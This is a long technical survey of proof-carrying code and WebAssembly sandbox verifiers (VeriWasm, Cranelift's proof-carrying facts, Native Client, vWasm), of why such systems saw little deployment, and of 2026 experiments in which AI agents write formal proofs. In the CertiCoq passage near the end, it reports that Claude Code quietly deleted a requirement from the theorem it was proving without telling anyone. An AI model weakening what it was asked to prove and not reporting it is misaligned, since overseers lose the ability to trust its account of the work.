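For heap accesses, VeriWasm tracks whether each register holds the heap's starting address and whether its value is below 2³². Consider two instructions:

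```
mov eax, eax                   keep only the lowest 32 bits of rax
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]    read from the heap
```

Lucet always passes the heap's starting address in rdi. After the first instruction, rax and the constant 0x48 are both below 2³², so their sum is less than 8 GiB, the space Lucet reserves for each heap and its guard pages. VeriWasm therefore accepts the read. It makes similar checks on the stack, global variables, jumps and calls.

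Johnson and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove the analysis sound. They defined a language of 19 instructions, w64, to represent Lucet's machine code. As in Necula and Lee's abstract machine, a program that breaks a safety rule gets stuck, meaning it has no next step. They proved that if VeriWasm accepts a program, no state reachable from the start of any of the program's functions is stuck. The proof took 500 lines, plus 1,300 lines of definitions. It exposed serious flaws in early versions of the tool. For example, VeriWasm relied on rdi holding the heap's starting address at the beginning of every function, but didn't check this before each call.

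The theorem doesn't cover the disassembler or the translation from Intel instructions into w64, and it depends on w64 being an accurate model. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) reports that VeriWasm missed the 2021 Fastly bug because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly.

VeriWasm caught all 11 sandbox bugs that Johnson and colleagues collected from Lucet and older systems. It also accepted all 119 ordinary programs they tried, including 103 from Fastly's production servers. Checking Fastly's programs took a median of 1.85 seconds, and the slowest took about three minutes. This was fast enough for nightly builds but too slow for compiling programs on demand.

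Wasmtime later replaced Lucet, and Fallin tried to adapt VeriWasm to it. Fallin's proposal for a new tool explains why this failed:

- A Lucet program had one heap, and its address was always in rdi. A Wasmtime program can have several, and the machine code loads their addresses from a data structure into whichever registers are free.
- VeriWasm supported only static memories, which rely on a large reserved region. Wasmtime also has dynamic memories, where the code compares each address with the memory's current length.
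- Newer versions of Cranelift rearranged address calculations more aggressively and added protection against Spectre attacks.

A prototype limited to one static memory increased compilation time by 30%. Fallin also tried recording a symbolic formula for each register, but this did not work out. Another developer, Martin Fink, built a similar checker that handled dynamic memories but, like Fallin, found the approach complex and hard to scale. Fallin estimated that a different design would take about a month to build.

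### Facts attached to values

When Wasmtime translates WebAssembly into Cranelift's intermediate language, it has the information that shows why each memory access should be safe, which VeriWasm had to reconstruct from the machine code. In Fallin's design, the translator records this information as facts about the values used to calculate the address. It also supplies memory types, which describe the layout of the host's data structures. Fallin (2023) considered more elaborate memory types, with arrays and nested structures, but dropped them because they were becoming too complicated.

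Here is a simplified version of an example from Fallin's 2025 talk:

```
Memory types:
  context   88 bytes; byte 80 onwards holds the heap's starting address
  heap      6 GiB, of which the last 2 GiB are guard pages

Code:                                  Fact about the result:
  c = address of the context           start of context
  a = lowest 32 bits of the input
  b = a, extended with zeros           0 to 2³² − 1
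  h = load from c + 80                 start of heap
  p = h + b                            heap, offset 0 to 2³² − 1
  x = load 8 bytes from p (checked)
```

The compiler carries these facts through its optimiser and through lowering, the stage that replaces intermediate instructions with those of the actual processor. The checker then examines each instruction that has a fact attached:

- A 32-bit number extended with zeros lies between 0 and 2³² − 1, so the fact about b is true.
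- The memory type for the context shows that the word at c + 80 is the heap's starting address, so the fact about h is true.
- Adding b to h gives an offset between 0 and 2³² − 1, so the fact about p is true.
- The final load can touch no byte beyond offset 2³² + 6, which is within the 6 GiB region, so the load is safe.

If the compiler combines the last addition and the load into one machine instruction, the checker works out the intermediate range itself. In all other cases it relies on the supplied facts, which keeps the check fast. For static memories, the check added only about 1% to compilation time.

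The method should catch errors like the 2023 bug. If the compiler moved a multiplication by 8 into the load, the checker would calculate a possible offset of almost 32 GiB and reject the code. But the checker would probably have missed the 2021 bug, because the check ran before Cranelift assigned values to registers, when the upper half of the address was still zero.

A working version would have removed the optimiser and the lowering stage from the trusted base. The host would still have had to trust the register allocator, the memory types and the Wasmtime runtime, which performs tasks such as enlarging a program's memory. The checker examined only memory accesses that the translator had marked as "checked". Fallin deferred a stricter mode that would forbid unmarked accesses.

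Customers still supplied ordinary WebAssembly, without the certificates that came with the packet filters of 1996, and Wasmtime created and checked the facts on the host. The feature protected the host from mistakes in its own compiler, much as Necula and Lee's certifier had helped them find bugs in Touchstone.

### Trouble with dynamic memories

A dynamic memory needs an explicit comparison with its current length. Using b, h and p from the example above, the code for reading one byte is roughly:

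```
bad = (b ≥ length)
p   = h + b
q   = 0 if bad, otherwise p
x   = load from q
```

The load is safe because q is either a valid heap address or 0, and reading from address 0 stops the program. To prove this, the checker has to connect the comparison, the addition and the choice between the address and 0. The optimiser makes this harder by merging repeated calculations. If a program uses the same b in three memories, the checker may have to track that b is below 2³² and below the lengths of the second and third memories. The checker's work can grow with the square of the program's size.

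Fallin tried four ways to represent these facts:

1. Separate facts for fixed and changing limits failed because the optimiser could merge values that needed both.
2. A fact with one limit of each kind failed when a program had several dynamic memories.
3. Sets of upper and lower limits were too slow.
4. A solver for systems of inequalities was also too slow.

By 2025 Fallin had another idea, which was to keep the whole bounds check as a single operation until the compiler emitted machine code. The checker could then verify it as a unit instead of reassembling the argument from scattered instructions.

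In November 2023, however, Fallin had announced that Cranelift's proof-carrying code covered both static and dynamic memories and was complete, at least in theory. The tests compiled a program under a range of memory settings. Fallin later proposed random tests that would put several loads into one function so that the optimiser would merge them, but the proposal covered only static memories. The early tests may therefore have missed the merged calculations that caused trouble for dynamic memories.

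### Removal

The feature also began to reject correct programs. A developer called feilongjiang reported that it had rejected a standard matrix-multiplication benchmark. A change to the optimiser had labelled 32-bit constants as 64-bit. The checker could not confirm that 8 plus 71,072 was 71,080, because the facts about the two numbers had different widths. Fallin replied that nobody was actively working on the feature. Later, a user reported on Wasmtime's issue tracker that a program loaded under Wasmtime 37.0.2 but failed under 38.0.1, because the checker had no rule for one of the machine instructions.

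That discussion prompted the removal. Fallin (2026) writes in *PCC* that the feature "basically worked" for static memories but never for dynamic ones. Other work then took priority, and the developers didn't update the checker as they added optimisations and machine instructions. The feature never became a production option or part of Wasmtime's regular random testing. On 18 March 2026, Fallin proposed deleting the code, and the project did so on 31 March.

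Fallin still believes the feature can be built, and next time would develop it on a separate branch until it worked with every memory configuration.

### Flaws found with language models

Nine days after the removal, Wasmtime's maintainers published 12 security advisories, triple the number for the whole of 2025. They had found 11 of the flaws in three weeks with AI agents that searched the code and tried to reproduce each suspected bug. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists them:

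| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Critical | Within the feature's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranelift | 2 | 1 | partly |
| Winch, a newer compiler | 4 | 1 | no |
| Passing strings between components | 3 | 0 | no |
| Other runtime code | 2 | 0 | no |

Keeping the proof-carrying code feature would not have prevented the critical Cranelift flaw, although the feature was designed to catch this kind of error. On 64-bit ARM processors, a faulty lowering rule could make the machine code check one address against the memory's length and then load from another. A malicious program could use this to read or write anywhere in the host's memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) notes that the flaw required a memory with 64-bit addresses and was dangerous only with explicit bounds checks. The proof-carrying code feature supported only 32-bit addresses and had never worked for dynamic checks.

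The other Cranelift flaw made some Intel processors load 16 bytes instead of 8, according to Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1357*. The proof-carrying code feature would probably have accepted the larger load for static memories, because it counted the guard pages as part of the heap.

The critical Winch flaw resembled the 2021 Fastly bug because Winch treated the upper half of a register as zero when it might not be. Winch is a separate compiler, so Cranelift's checker would not have covered its output.

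Researchers had verified Cranelift's lowering rules with an SMT solver, but their model was also out of date and didn't include the change that introduced the critical flaw. Once they updated the model, the solver found the same bug that the AI agents had found. The maintainers now plan to run this verification on every change to the rules.

### vWasm: proving the compiler once

Bosamiya and colleagues wrote vWasm, a compiler from WebAssembly to Intel machine code, in the proof assistant F*. They proved that its output always stays inside the sandbox, even if the input is malicious, so there is no need to check each compiled program. Unlike CompCert's theorem, theirs doesn't show that the output behaves like the source program.

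A proven compiler such as vWasm can be easier to reason about than the output of an ordinary one, because it produces only instructions its designers chose, and the proof needs to model only a small, simple part of the processor's behaviour. A checker such as VeriWasm has to analyse whatever an independent optimising compiler produces. But programs compiled with vWasm run more slowly than those from ordinary compilers, though faster than interpreted ones. Fallin ruled out proving all of Cranelift, which has about 200,000 lines of code, because the team could not spend something like a century of engineering work on it or accept tight limits on optimisation.

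Bosamiya and colleagues also built rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into safe Rust and compiles the result with the ordinary Rust compiler. The compiled programs run about as fast as those from other WebAssembly compilers. This approach needs no new proofs, but the host has to trust the Rust compiler.

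## Why few of these systems were deployed

Most of the systems described so far were never used outside research or are no longer used, but a few are in daily use worldwide. The table compares these systems and adds two more. Native Client was Google's sandbox for running machine code in the Chrome browser. Mobius was a European research project on certificates for Java programs on mobile phones.

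| System | Property certified | Certificate | Who produces it | What the host trusts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filters (1996) | memory safety | logical proof | programmer, with a prover | formula generator, proof rules, checker | research prototype |
| Special J (2000) | Java's type safety, in machine code | proof, later an oracle string | compiler and prover | generator, rules and checker (about 25,000 lines) | no known users |
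| Princeton's foundational system (1999–2005) | memory safety | proof from basic logic | compiler, using proved typing rules | processor model, policy and checker (about 2,700 lines) | ended |
| Java stack maps (2006) | type safety of bytecode | types at branch targets | standard Java compiler | verifier, just-in-time compiler, runtime | general use |
| WebAssembly (2017) | type safety of WebAssembly code | declared types | any compiler that targets it | validator, compiler, runtime | general use |
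| Mobius (2005–2009) | memory use, information flow and others | proofs, types or invariants | compilers and analysers, sometimes people | checker, Java runtime | ended |
| Native Client (2009) | confinement of machine code | layout of the code itself | modified compilers | validator, runtime | withdrawn |
| CompCert's register check | output behaves like input | the register assignment | unproved search algorithm | proof assistant, language definitions | commercial use |
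| seL4's binary validation (2013) | machine code refines the C code | matching points in the two programs | search program | SMT solvers, processor model, validator | unfinished rewrite in 2025 |
| Cranelift's facts (2023) | memory accesses stay in the sandbox | facts about values | Wasmtime | checker, register allocator, runtime | deleted in March 2026 |
| BCF (2025) | conditions the eBPF verifier cannot establish | solver's proof | solver outside the kernel | eBPF verifier, formula builder, proof checker | apparently not merged into Linux |

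### Proofs were costly to produce

Proofs can take a lot of work. In 2009, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that this is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. He argues that bugs in most software cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Morrisett, one of the designers of typed assembly language, blamed "simple economics" in *Technical Perspective*. In the 1980s and 1990s, the industry cared more about releasing products quickly than about correctness.

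The seL4 proof covers full correctness, whereas Special J proved type safety without human help and still had no known users. Java compilers generate stack maps automatically, and most programmers don't notice. The effort of producing proofs therefore cannot explain why certificates of type safety for machine code didn't spread.

Richer properties are harder to certify. Mobile Resource Guarantees, the project that preceded Mobius, certified how much memory a program would allocate. Its simplest type system counts one unit for creating a list cell, adds the counts of steps in sequence, and takes the larger count when a program branches. It gives a bound of 3 for a function that builds a three-element list, but no bound for a recursive function that copies a list of any length, because that function allocates on every call. A more advanced version could derive bounds that grow with the size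 of the input.

In *Mobile Resource Guarantees*, Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues explain that they had found the usual verification conditions too complex for a proof assistant to solve automatically, even for simple properties. Their compiler instead turned each typing argument directly into a proof, which works only if a type system already contains the argument. A 2005 talk, *Open Problems With Certifying Compilation*, raised the same difficulty. A certifying compiler starts from source code and a proof about that code. The type checker supplies this proof for type safety, but a person had to supply it for most other policies.

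### Proofs were large

Proof size alone doesn't seem to explain why few of these systems were deployed. The general proof in the Exoverifier prototype took up 28 MB, which is a lot to send with a small kernel extension. But Special J didn't attract users even though its oracle strings were only 15% of the size of the code, and Sun adopted stack maps for small Java devices even though the early ones were about half the size of the code.

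Sannella and colleagues did have to compromise to keep their certificates small. They sent short scripts for the proof assistant Isabelle instead of complete proofs, which kept the certificates to 22–32% of the size of the code, close to the 20% that people in the field often quoted as acceptable. The host then had to run all of Isabelle to check them, which was reasonable for a powerful server but not for a phone.

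The Mobius researchers found ways around this. Some of their certificates contained invariants made of linear inequalities, and the phone had to confirm that one set of inequalities implied another. For example, to show that *x* ≤ 5 and *y* ≤ 3 imply 2*x* + *y* ≤ 13, the certificate supplies the multipliers 2 and 1. The phone then doubles the first inequality and adds the second, without any search. Jensen's *Proof compression and the Mobius PCC architecture for embedded devices* also describes leaving out facts that the policy doesn't need or that the checker can work out itself. The researchers generated checkers from definitions in the proof assistant Coq and ran them on several types of mobile device.

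The producer can even avoid sending a proof. In *Programs from Proofs* (2017), the producer rewrites the program so that a simple analysis is enough to show it is safe. None of the systems in the table seems to have failed mainly because its certificates were too big.

### Policies were hard to write and kept changing

The Java Security Manager shows how a policy can become unmanageable. It controlled which files, network connections and other resources a Java program could use. It relied on run-time checks instead of certificates, but a system based on proofs would have needed a similar policy.

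Java 1.0 had only eight packages of core libraries, so its developers could add a check to every sensitive operation. As the libraries grew, the developers had dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks, and had to review every new feature against them. Some permissions allowed a series of individually harmless operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

A developer who only wanted to restrict which files a Java program could read also had to list every other permission that the program and its libraries needed. The easiest solution was to grant all permissions, which defeated the purpose. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) reports that only a handful of applications came with their own policies. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley expected that the vast majority of applications would be unaffected.

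Linux has a similar problem with the kernel functions that eBPF programs can call. According to *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, developers increasingly use these functions to get around the verifier's limits, and so lose its safety guarantees.

Memory isolation is much easier to specify. A WebAssembly program may access only its own memory, however many libraries the host offers. This explanation therefore applies mainly to policies about resources and data. The Mobius project aimed to enforce policies of this kind, including limits on text messages and on what a program could do with a user's contacts.

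### The guarantee was narrower than buyers wanted

A certificate of type safety leaves many attacks possible. Most known attacks by Java applets exploited bugs in the libraries, and Special J would not have stopped them. Java's Security Manager covered more than type safety, but according to OpenJDK, it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software problems on a 2020 industry list.

WebAssembly's guarantee is narrower still, because a C program compiled to it can overwrite its own data. WebAssembly is widely used nonetheless. A WebAssembly program can reach files or the network only through functions that the host supplies, so the host can confine it by supplying few of them. A narrow guarantee is therefore useful if the host controls everything else the program can do. Java applets were much harder to control in this way because they ran alongside a large and growing library of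 trusted code.

### Checkers and compilers had to be maintained together

Cranelift's developers deleted their proof-carrying code after its checker fell behind the compiler, and seL4's validation tool fell behind both the kernel and GCC. *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture* points out that developing a compiler and its correctness proof together is a poor fit for open-source compilers, because their communities change them constantly.

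Native Client avoided this problem by giving compilers a short list of fixed rules. The rules had to deal with an awkward feature of Intel processors, whose instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions, which a checker may never have examined. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, prevented this with rules that included the following:

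- The program cannot change its code after loading.
- No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.
- Reading the code from start to finish finds every instruction that the program can reach.
- A jump to a fixed address goes to one of those instructions.
- A jump to a computed address first clears the lowest five bits of that address.

The last rule requires this pair of instructions:

```
and eax, 0xffffffe0     clear the lowest five bits
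jmp eax                 jump to the result
```

If eax contains 1,000, the program jumps to 992, which is 31 × 32. No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary, so one must start at 992, and the validator has already examined it. The two instructions must be in the same 32-byte block, because otherwise another computed jump could land on the second and skip the first.

The validator also rejected instructions that call the operating system directly, and the processor's own memory protection confined reads and writes. The layout of the code served as the certificate, and the host didn't have to trust the compiler. The validator contained fewer than 600 C statements. Standard benchmarks ran about 5% slower on average.

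Johnson and colleagues write that their checker, VeriWasm, had to be more complicated than Native Client's because WebAssembly compilers optimise code after inserting the safety checks. Native Client's compiler kept each check inside the same 32-byte block as the operation it protected. A WebAssembly compiler may move a check out of its loop or remove it as redundant. A checker of its output has to allow for these changes, and new optimisations can break it.

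Even a small validator can have bugs. Participants in a contest run by Google found exploitable ones in an early version of its validator. *RockSalt* (2012), by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, presented a replacement that they had largely proved correct. It used 80 lines of C and automatically generated tables. According to the slides for *Verified Software Based Fault Isolation*, it checked a large test program in 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for Google's version. RockSalt checked about a million instructions a second. An earlier verifier for a similar policy, by Zhao and colleagues, used a general theorem prover and took about two and a half hours to check a program of 300 instructions.

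### Cheaper rivals were good enough

Google withdrew Native Client even though it had none of the problems discussed so far. Compilers produced the evidence automatically, there was no separate proof, the policy was short and the validator was tiny. Google introduced a portable version, PNaCl, in 2013, but it didn't work well in other companies' browsers. Nelson (2017), in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!*, announced PNaCl's removal from most of Chrome, citing low usage and growing support for WebAssembly. Dunk (2023), in *PSA*, expected that ending Native Client support for browser extensions outside ChromeOS would affect only a small number of them. ChromeOS (2025) set April 2026 as the final date for support on the last managed devices.

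WebAssembly gave developers a format that worked in every major browser, but the browser's security then depended on the correctness of the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. This may have seemed a small loss, because Chrome already depended on a JavaScript compiler in the same way.

Code signing also competed with certificates. The Mobius project aimed to do without central authorities, according to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. But it also designed a "wholesale" scheme in which a phone operator checks each certificate and signs the program. The phone then checks only the signature, according to the project's poster. The scheme is practical, but it makes the certificate optional, because an operator that users trust can replace the proof with any other kind of review.

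Apple and Google opened their app stores in 2008, while Mobius was still running. These stores now combine central review with signatures and a sandbox on the phone. There is little sign that any operator adopted Mobius's certificates, although the consortium included France Telecom and had chosen a platform available on more than a billion devices.

Java moved from checking code towards trusting its supplier. The original applets ran in a sandbox, but later a signed applet could get the same access as a local program. Browsers eventually stopped supporting the plug-in that ran applets, and Java 26, released in March 2026, removed the last of the applet software. Race (2025) explains in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that disabling the Security Manager had already made the sandbox impossible. OpenJDK now recommends isolating the entire Java runtime with containers or virtual machines.

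Safe languages met much of the remaining demand. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* says that most early work on proof-carrying code focused on memory safety, which languages such as Rust now check automatically. But this check normally happens on the producer's machine, and the compiled program carries no evidence of it, so a host that receives only the binary must trust whoever built it. This is often acceptable because most organisations mainly compile their own code or buy from suppliers they know.

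These alternatives have well-known weaknesses. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes how a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added malicious code that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the code did come from the maintainer. A proof of memory safety wouldn't have helped either, since JavaScript is already memory-safe. Stopping the attack would have required a policy about what the package could do with its users' data, and such policies are hard to write.

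Process isolation has a different weakness, which is speed. Fastly therefore separates its customers' programs with WebAssembly, and packet filters run in the kernel for the same reason. Mozilla also uses WebAssembly to confine some third-party libraries inside Firefox. Checking untrusted code before it runs has lasted mainly where the code has to share a process or a kernel with its host.

### Producers bore the cost while consumers had the benefit

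Kleppmann notes that bugs usually harm users rather than developers, so developers have too little reason to pay for proofs. Mobius had the same problem, because application developers would have had to adopt new tools while phone owners and operators would have received most of the benefit.

Packet filters gave producers some incentive to supply proofs, because an application that supplied one got a faster filter, but the saving was tiny in absolute terms. BCF gives producers a stronger incentive, since Linux would otherwise reject their programs. But they can instead rewrite those programs so that Linux accepts them, as eBPF developers have long done.

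Java made stack maps compulsory for newer programs, so nobody had to persuade individual developers to supply them. A platform owner can do this only if supplying the certificate is almost no burden to producers, who may otherwise leave for another platform.

### Did the idea fail?

Thirty years after the packet filters, almost nobody ships a logical proof with a program. Yet Java virtual machines and WebAssembly hosts routinely check evidence from untrusted producers. The check is called bytecode verification in Java and validation in WebAssembly, and most developers have probably never heard of proof-carrying code. Java still uses its checker, although applets, the untrusted programs that first made it necessary, have fallen out of use.

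The research was also influential. In 2004 a committee chose Necula and Lee's paper on Touchstone as one of 50 from two decades of a leading programming-languages conference, based on impact and technical excellence, and reprinted it with a retrospective. Lee was on the committee, but members left the discussion of their own papers (McKinley 2004, *20 Years of the ACM SIGPLAN Conference on Programming Language Design*).

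Type declarations are, in part, a modest version of the original idea. Necula and Lee wanted hosts to check optimised machine code against policies that the hosts chose, whereas Java and WebAssembly hosts only check an intermediate language against fixed typing rules. Only these special cases, which took less effort than the general method, came into wide use.

Available alternatives and a lack of incentives best explain this pattern. They account for both the fate of Native Client, which had few technical problems, and the success of stack maps, which Java made compulsory. The work that proofs require and the difficulty of writing policies explain why certificates rarely went beyond memory and type safety. Maintenance explains the more recent losses at Cranelift and seL4. This ranking is uncertain because there are so few cases, and some probably ended for several reasons. But it suggests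 that proofs that took less work would remove only some of the obstacles. Richer certificates would become practical and easier to keep up to date, but a host would still need a policy worth proving and a reason to demand the proof.

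## Experiments in which AI systems write the proofs

AI systems have made proofs about programs much cheaper, but the saving depends on how much they have to write. Sometimes people supply the code and the specification, and the AI writes only the proof. In other experiments it also writes the code, or even the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) tests these tasks separately on about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. Its specifications are for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs with an SMT solver. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores of the ten models in the original evaluation, with one attempt at each task:

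| Given | To write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| description | code | 92% |
| description | specification | 48% |
| specification and code | proof | 14% |
| description | all three | 5% |

That was in May 2026. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported a proof for every problem.

### Retrying after a rejected proof

Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a software verification company, translated the code and specifications into Lean. They gave the theorems to an agent, a language model that can run tools and act on the results. If Lean rejects a proof, the agent receives the failed step and the remaining goals, then revises the proof and tries again. It is not allowed to change the code or the theorem, and the final check rejects any proof that adds an axiom.

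One problem asks for the digits of a number in reverse. The program's loop moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res` until `cur` is 0. The specification defines the answer with a recursive function, rev(cur, res), which performs the same step and returns `res` when `cur` is 0. Leaving aside negative numbers and overflow, the agent chose this loop invariant, where *R* is the correct answer:

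> rev(cur, res) = *R*

For the input 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Applying rev to any of these pairs gives 321. Each pass of the loop performs one step of rev, so the equation stays true. At the end `cur` is 0, so rev returns `res`, which must therefore equal *R*. The proof took the agent about two minutes and three submissions, and used 150 lines of Lean.

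Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs of all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, with three agents working in parallel. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check and the rest within seven checks, though the agents could also run private trials between checks.

Some of the improvement since May came from the newer model and some from the retries. To compare the two, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. However, no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the main run.

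Results on Verina, a benchmark of small programs in Lean, also suggest that feedback matters more than repeated guessing. According to *Eureka* (2026), general-purpose models solved 10.6–19.6% of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Four agent systems that revised their work using Lean's feedback each solved at least 84.7%. They used different models and budgets, so feedback probably explains only part of the gap.

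Retries cost money, but a cheap model can prove most of the theorems. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every VeriContest theorem first and proved 1,146 of them. Opus 5.5 proved the other 179, and the recorded cost fell to $643. Feedback isn't enough if the model is too weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it tried, even with up to ten checks for each.

Formal work also increases the computation needed for ordinary programming tasks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asks agents to fix reported problems in real software. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt when it only had to fix the problem, and 438,000 when it also had to write a specification and a proof.

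### Proofs for existing systems

Progress on small programs has been rapid. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing invariants and other hints in 782 programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The best score was 68% when researchers released the benchmark, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) had reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

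Real systems are harder because each proof may depend on definitions and lemmas from many files. AutoVerus, an early system for Rust, took a finished program and repaired its proof annotations until Verus accepted them. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 such tasks from larger Rust projects. In the same hands-off setup, o4-mini solved 17%, GPT-5 solved 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94%. Opus averaged 15 minutes and $13.70 per task. On 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, its success rate fell to 87% and its average cost rose to $52.

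The seL4 kernel provides a test with much larger human proofs to compare against. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, removed existing proofs from the seL4 project and tried to regenerate them. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 181,887 pairs, each containing the current goals in a proof and the next step a person took. Their system uses the model to search for a proof:

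1. The model suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. The proof assistant Isabelle tries each step, and simple rules repair some of the failures, for example by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with a similar real one.
3. Other tools discard duplicates and goals that have a counterexample.
4. The search continues from the results that the model's probabilities rank highest.
5. If the search fails, Isabelle's automatic proof tool, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the most promising partial proofs.

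For one theorem about integer overflow, the model generated 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and 52.3% of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 worth pursuing.

He and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones based on language models, and with Sledgehammer alone:

| Method | seL4 theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4o | 5.6% |
| FVEL, using a trained 7-billion-parameter model | 7.8% |
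| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% |
| He and colleagues | 77.6% |

The reported counts don't quite agree. The 2,167 successes and 692 failures give a success rate of 75.8%, but the lead over the other methods is large either way.

This success rate overstates the labour saved because many seL4 proofs are only a few lines long. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. He et al. also estimate that their system could save experts 79.8% of the effort, but that average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a long one. People had also already written all the theorem statements and the lemma libraries that the proofs use.

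The system proved 58% of the theorems within ten minutes, but a few very slow cases raised the average for a successful proof to 139 minutes. A version that used commercial models instead of the small trained one cost about $4.10 per theorem. He and colleagues did not test a current coding agent that plans a whole proof and chooses its own tools, so newer systems may do considerably better on long proofs.

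### A compiler proof modelled on an earlier one

CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Its developers have proved much of it correct. One of its passes gives a name to every intermediate result, which puts the program in administrative normal form (ANF):

```
Before:   f (g x)
After:    a = g x
          r = f a
          return r
```

CertiCoq can instead use a pass based on continuation-passing style (CPS), which human experts had already spent several months proving correct. In February 2026, Paraskevopoulou asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to adapt the CPS proof to the ANF pass (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026). Paraskevopoulou had earlier tried to write the ANF proof by hand but set it aside as too complex.

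The main theorem is that if a source program finishes and returns a value, the translated program returns a matching value. Two pieces of data match if they have the same form and their parts match, while any two functions count as matching. The proof compares pieces of translated code with each other using step-indexing, the technique from foundational proof-carrying code.

Claude's first version of the theorem had a gap. It didn't account for the code that runs after a translated piece, such as the call to f after `a = g x`. The corrected theorem covers any code *k* that might follow. Running the translated piece and then *k* must behave like running *k* with the piece's result already available. To prove the case "compute e₁, then e₂", Claude could then use the theorem twice:

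- for e₁, with the translation of e₂ and then *k* as the code that follows;
- for e₂, with *k* as the code that follows.

Paraskevopoulou pointed out the gap, and Claude fixed the theorem. Humans also supplied the proof technique, the finished CPS proof, the supporting definitions and 114 prompts. Most were instructions to continue or to start a particular task next, but a few were explanations of how to prove a difficult case. Paraskevopoulou wrote almost none of the proof directly, but did correct two commands near the end of one file.

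| | CPS proof | ANF proof |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | human experts | Claude Code, with guidance |
| Time | several months | about 96 hours |
| Total length (lines) | 5,294 | 7,783 |
| Main theorem (lines) | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| Programs that never finish | covered | not covered at first |

The logs show activity in 62.6 of those hours, during which Claude ran the Rocq compiler or build tool 872 times. It often worked unattended, sometimes for hours. Paraskevopoulou didn't record the human time and paid for Claude through a subscription, so the cost of this one proof is unclear. The time comparison is also biased towards Claude, because the human experts had to invent the technique that it reused. The ANF proof is longer partly because Claude writes more verbosely and partly because this pass requires some extra reasoning.

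The CPS proof handles programs that never finish by showing that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original. This fails for ANF because, under CertiCoq's way of counting, applying one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two afterwards. Claude first deleted the requirement from the theorem without telling anyone. The deletion was discovered when a later theorem needed the missing fact. Claude later explained the difficulty and produced a counterexample, but couldn't solve the problem.

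In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (April 2026), Paraskevopoulou reports extending the proof to programs that never finish. GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective at this than Claude.

### Writing the code and the proof together

An AI that writes both the program and its proof can choose a program that is easier to prove correct. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *P3* with the task of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element.

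One program compares the first element of a list with the largest number it finds in the rest. The proof has the same structure and shows that if *m* is the largest number in the rest, then the larger of *m* and the first element satisfies the specification for the whole list.

Another program goes through the list and keeps the largest number found so far. Its proof needs a more general lemma: for any starting value *s*, the result is either *s* or an element of the list, and is at least as large as *s* and every element. Because *s* does not appear in the specification, an AI that writes this program first may discover only later that it needs the lemma.

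P3, introduced in August 2026, therefore has the model sketch the program and the proof together before writing either in full. Li and colleagues tested it on Verina, on a collection of classical algorithms called AlgoVeri, and on Lean4Commit0, a new benchmark based on 108 software libraries. These are the percentages of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved:

| Method | Verina | AlgoVeri | Lean4Commit0 |
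|---|---|---|---|
| Lean tools, no set procedure | 68.8 | 39.0 | 13.9 |
| Code first, then proof | 68.3 | 40.3 | 17.6 |
| Plan the code only, then write code and proof | 69.8 | 44.8 | 13.9 |
| P3 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 22.2 |

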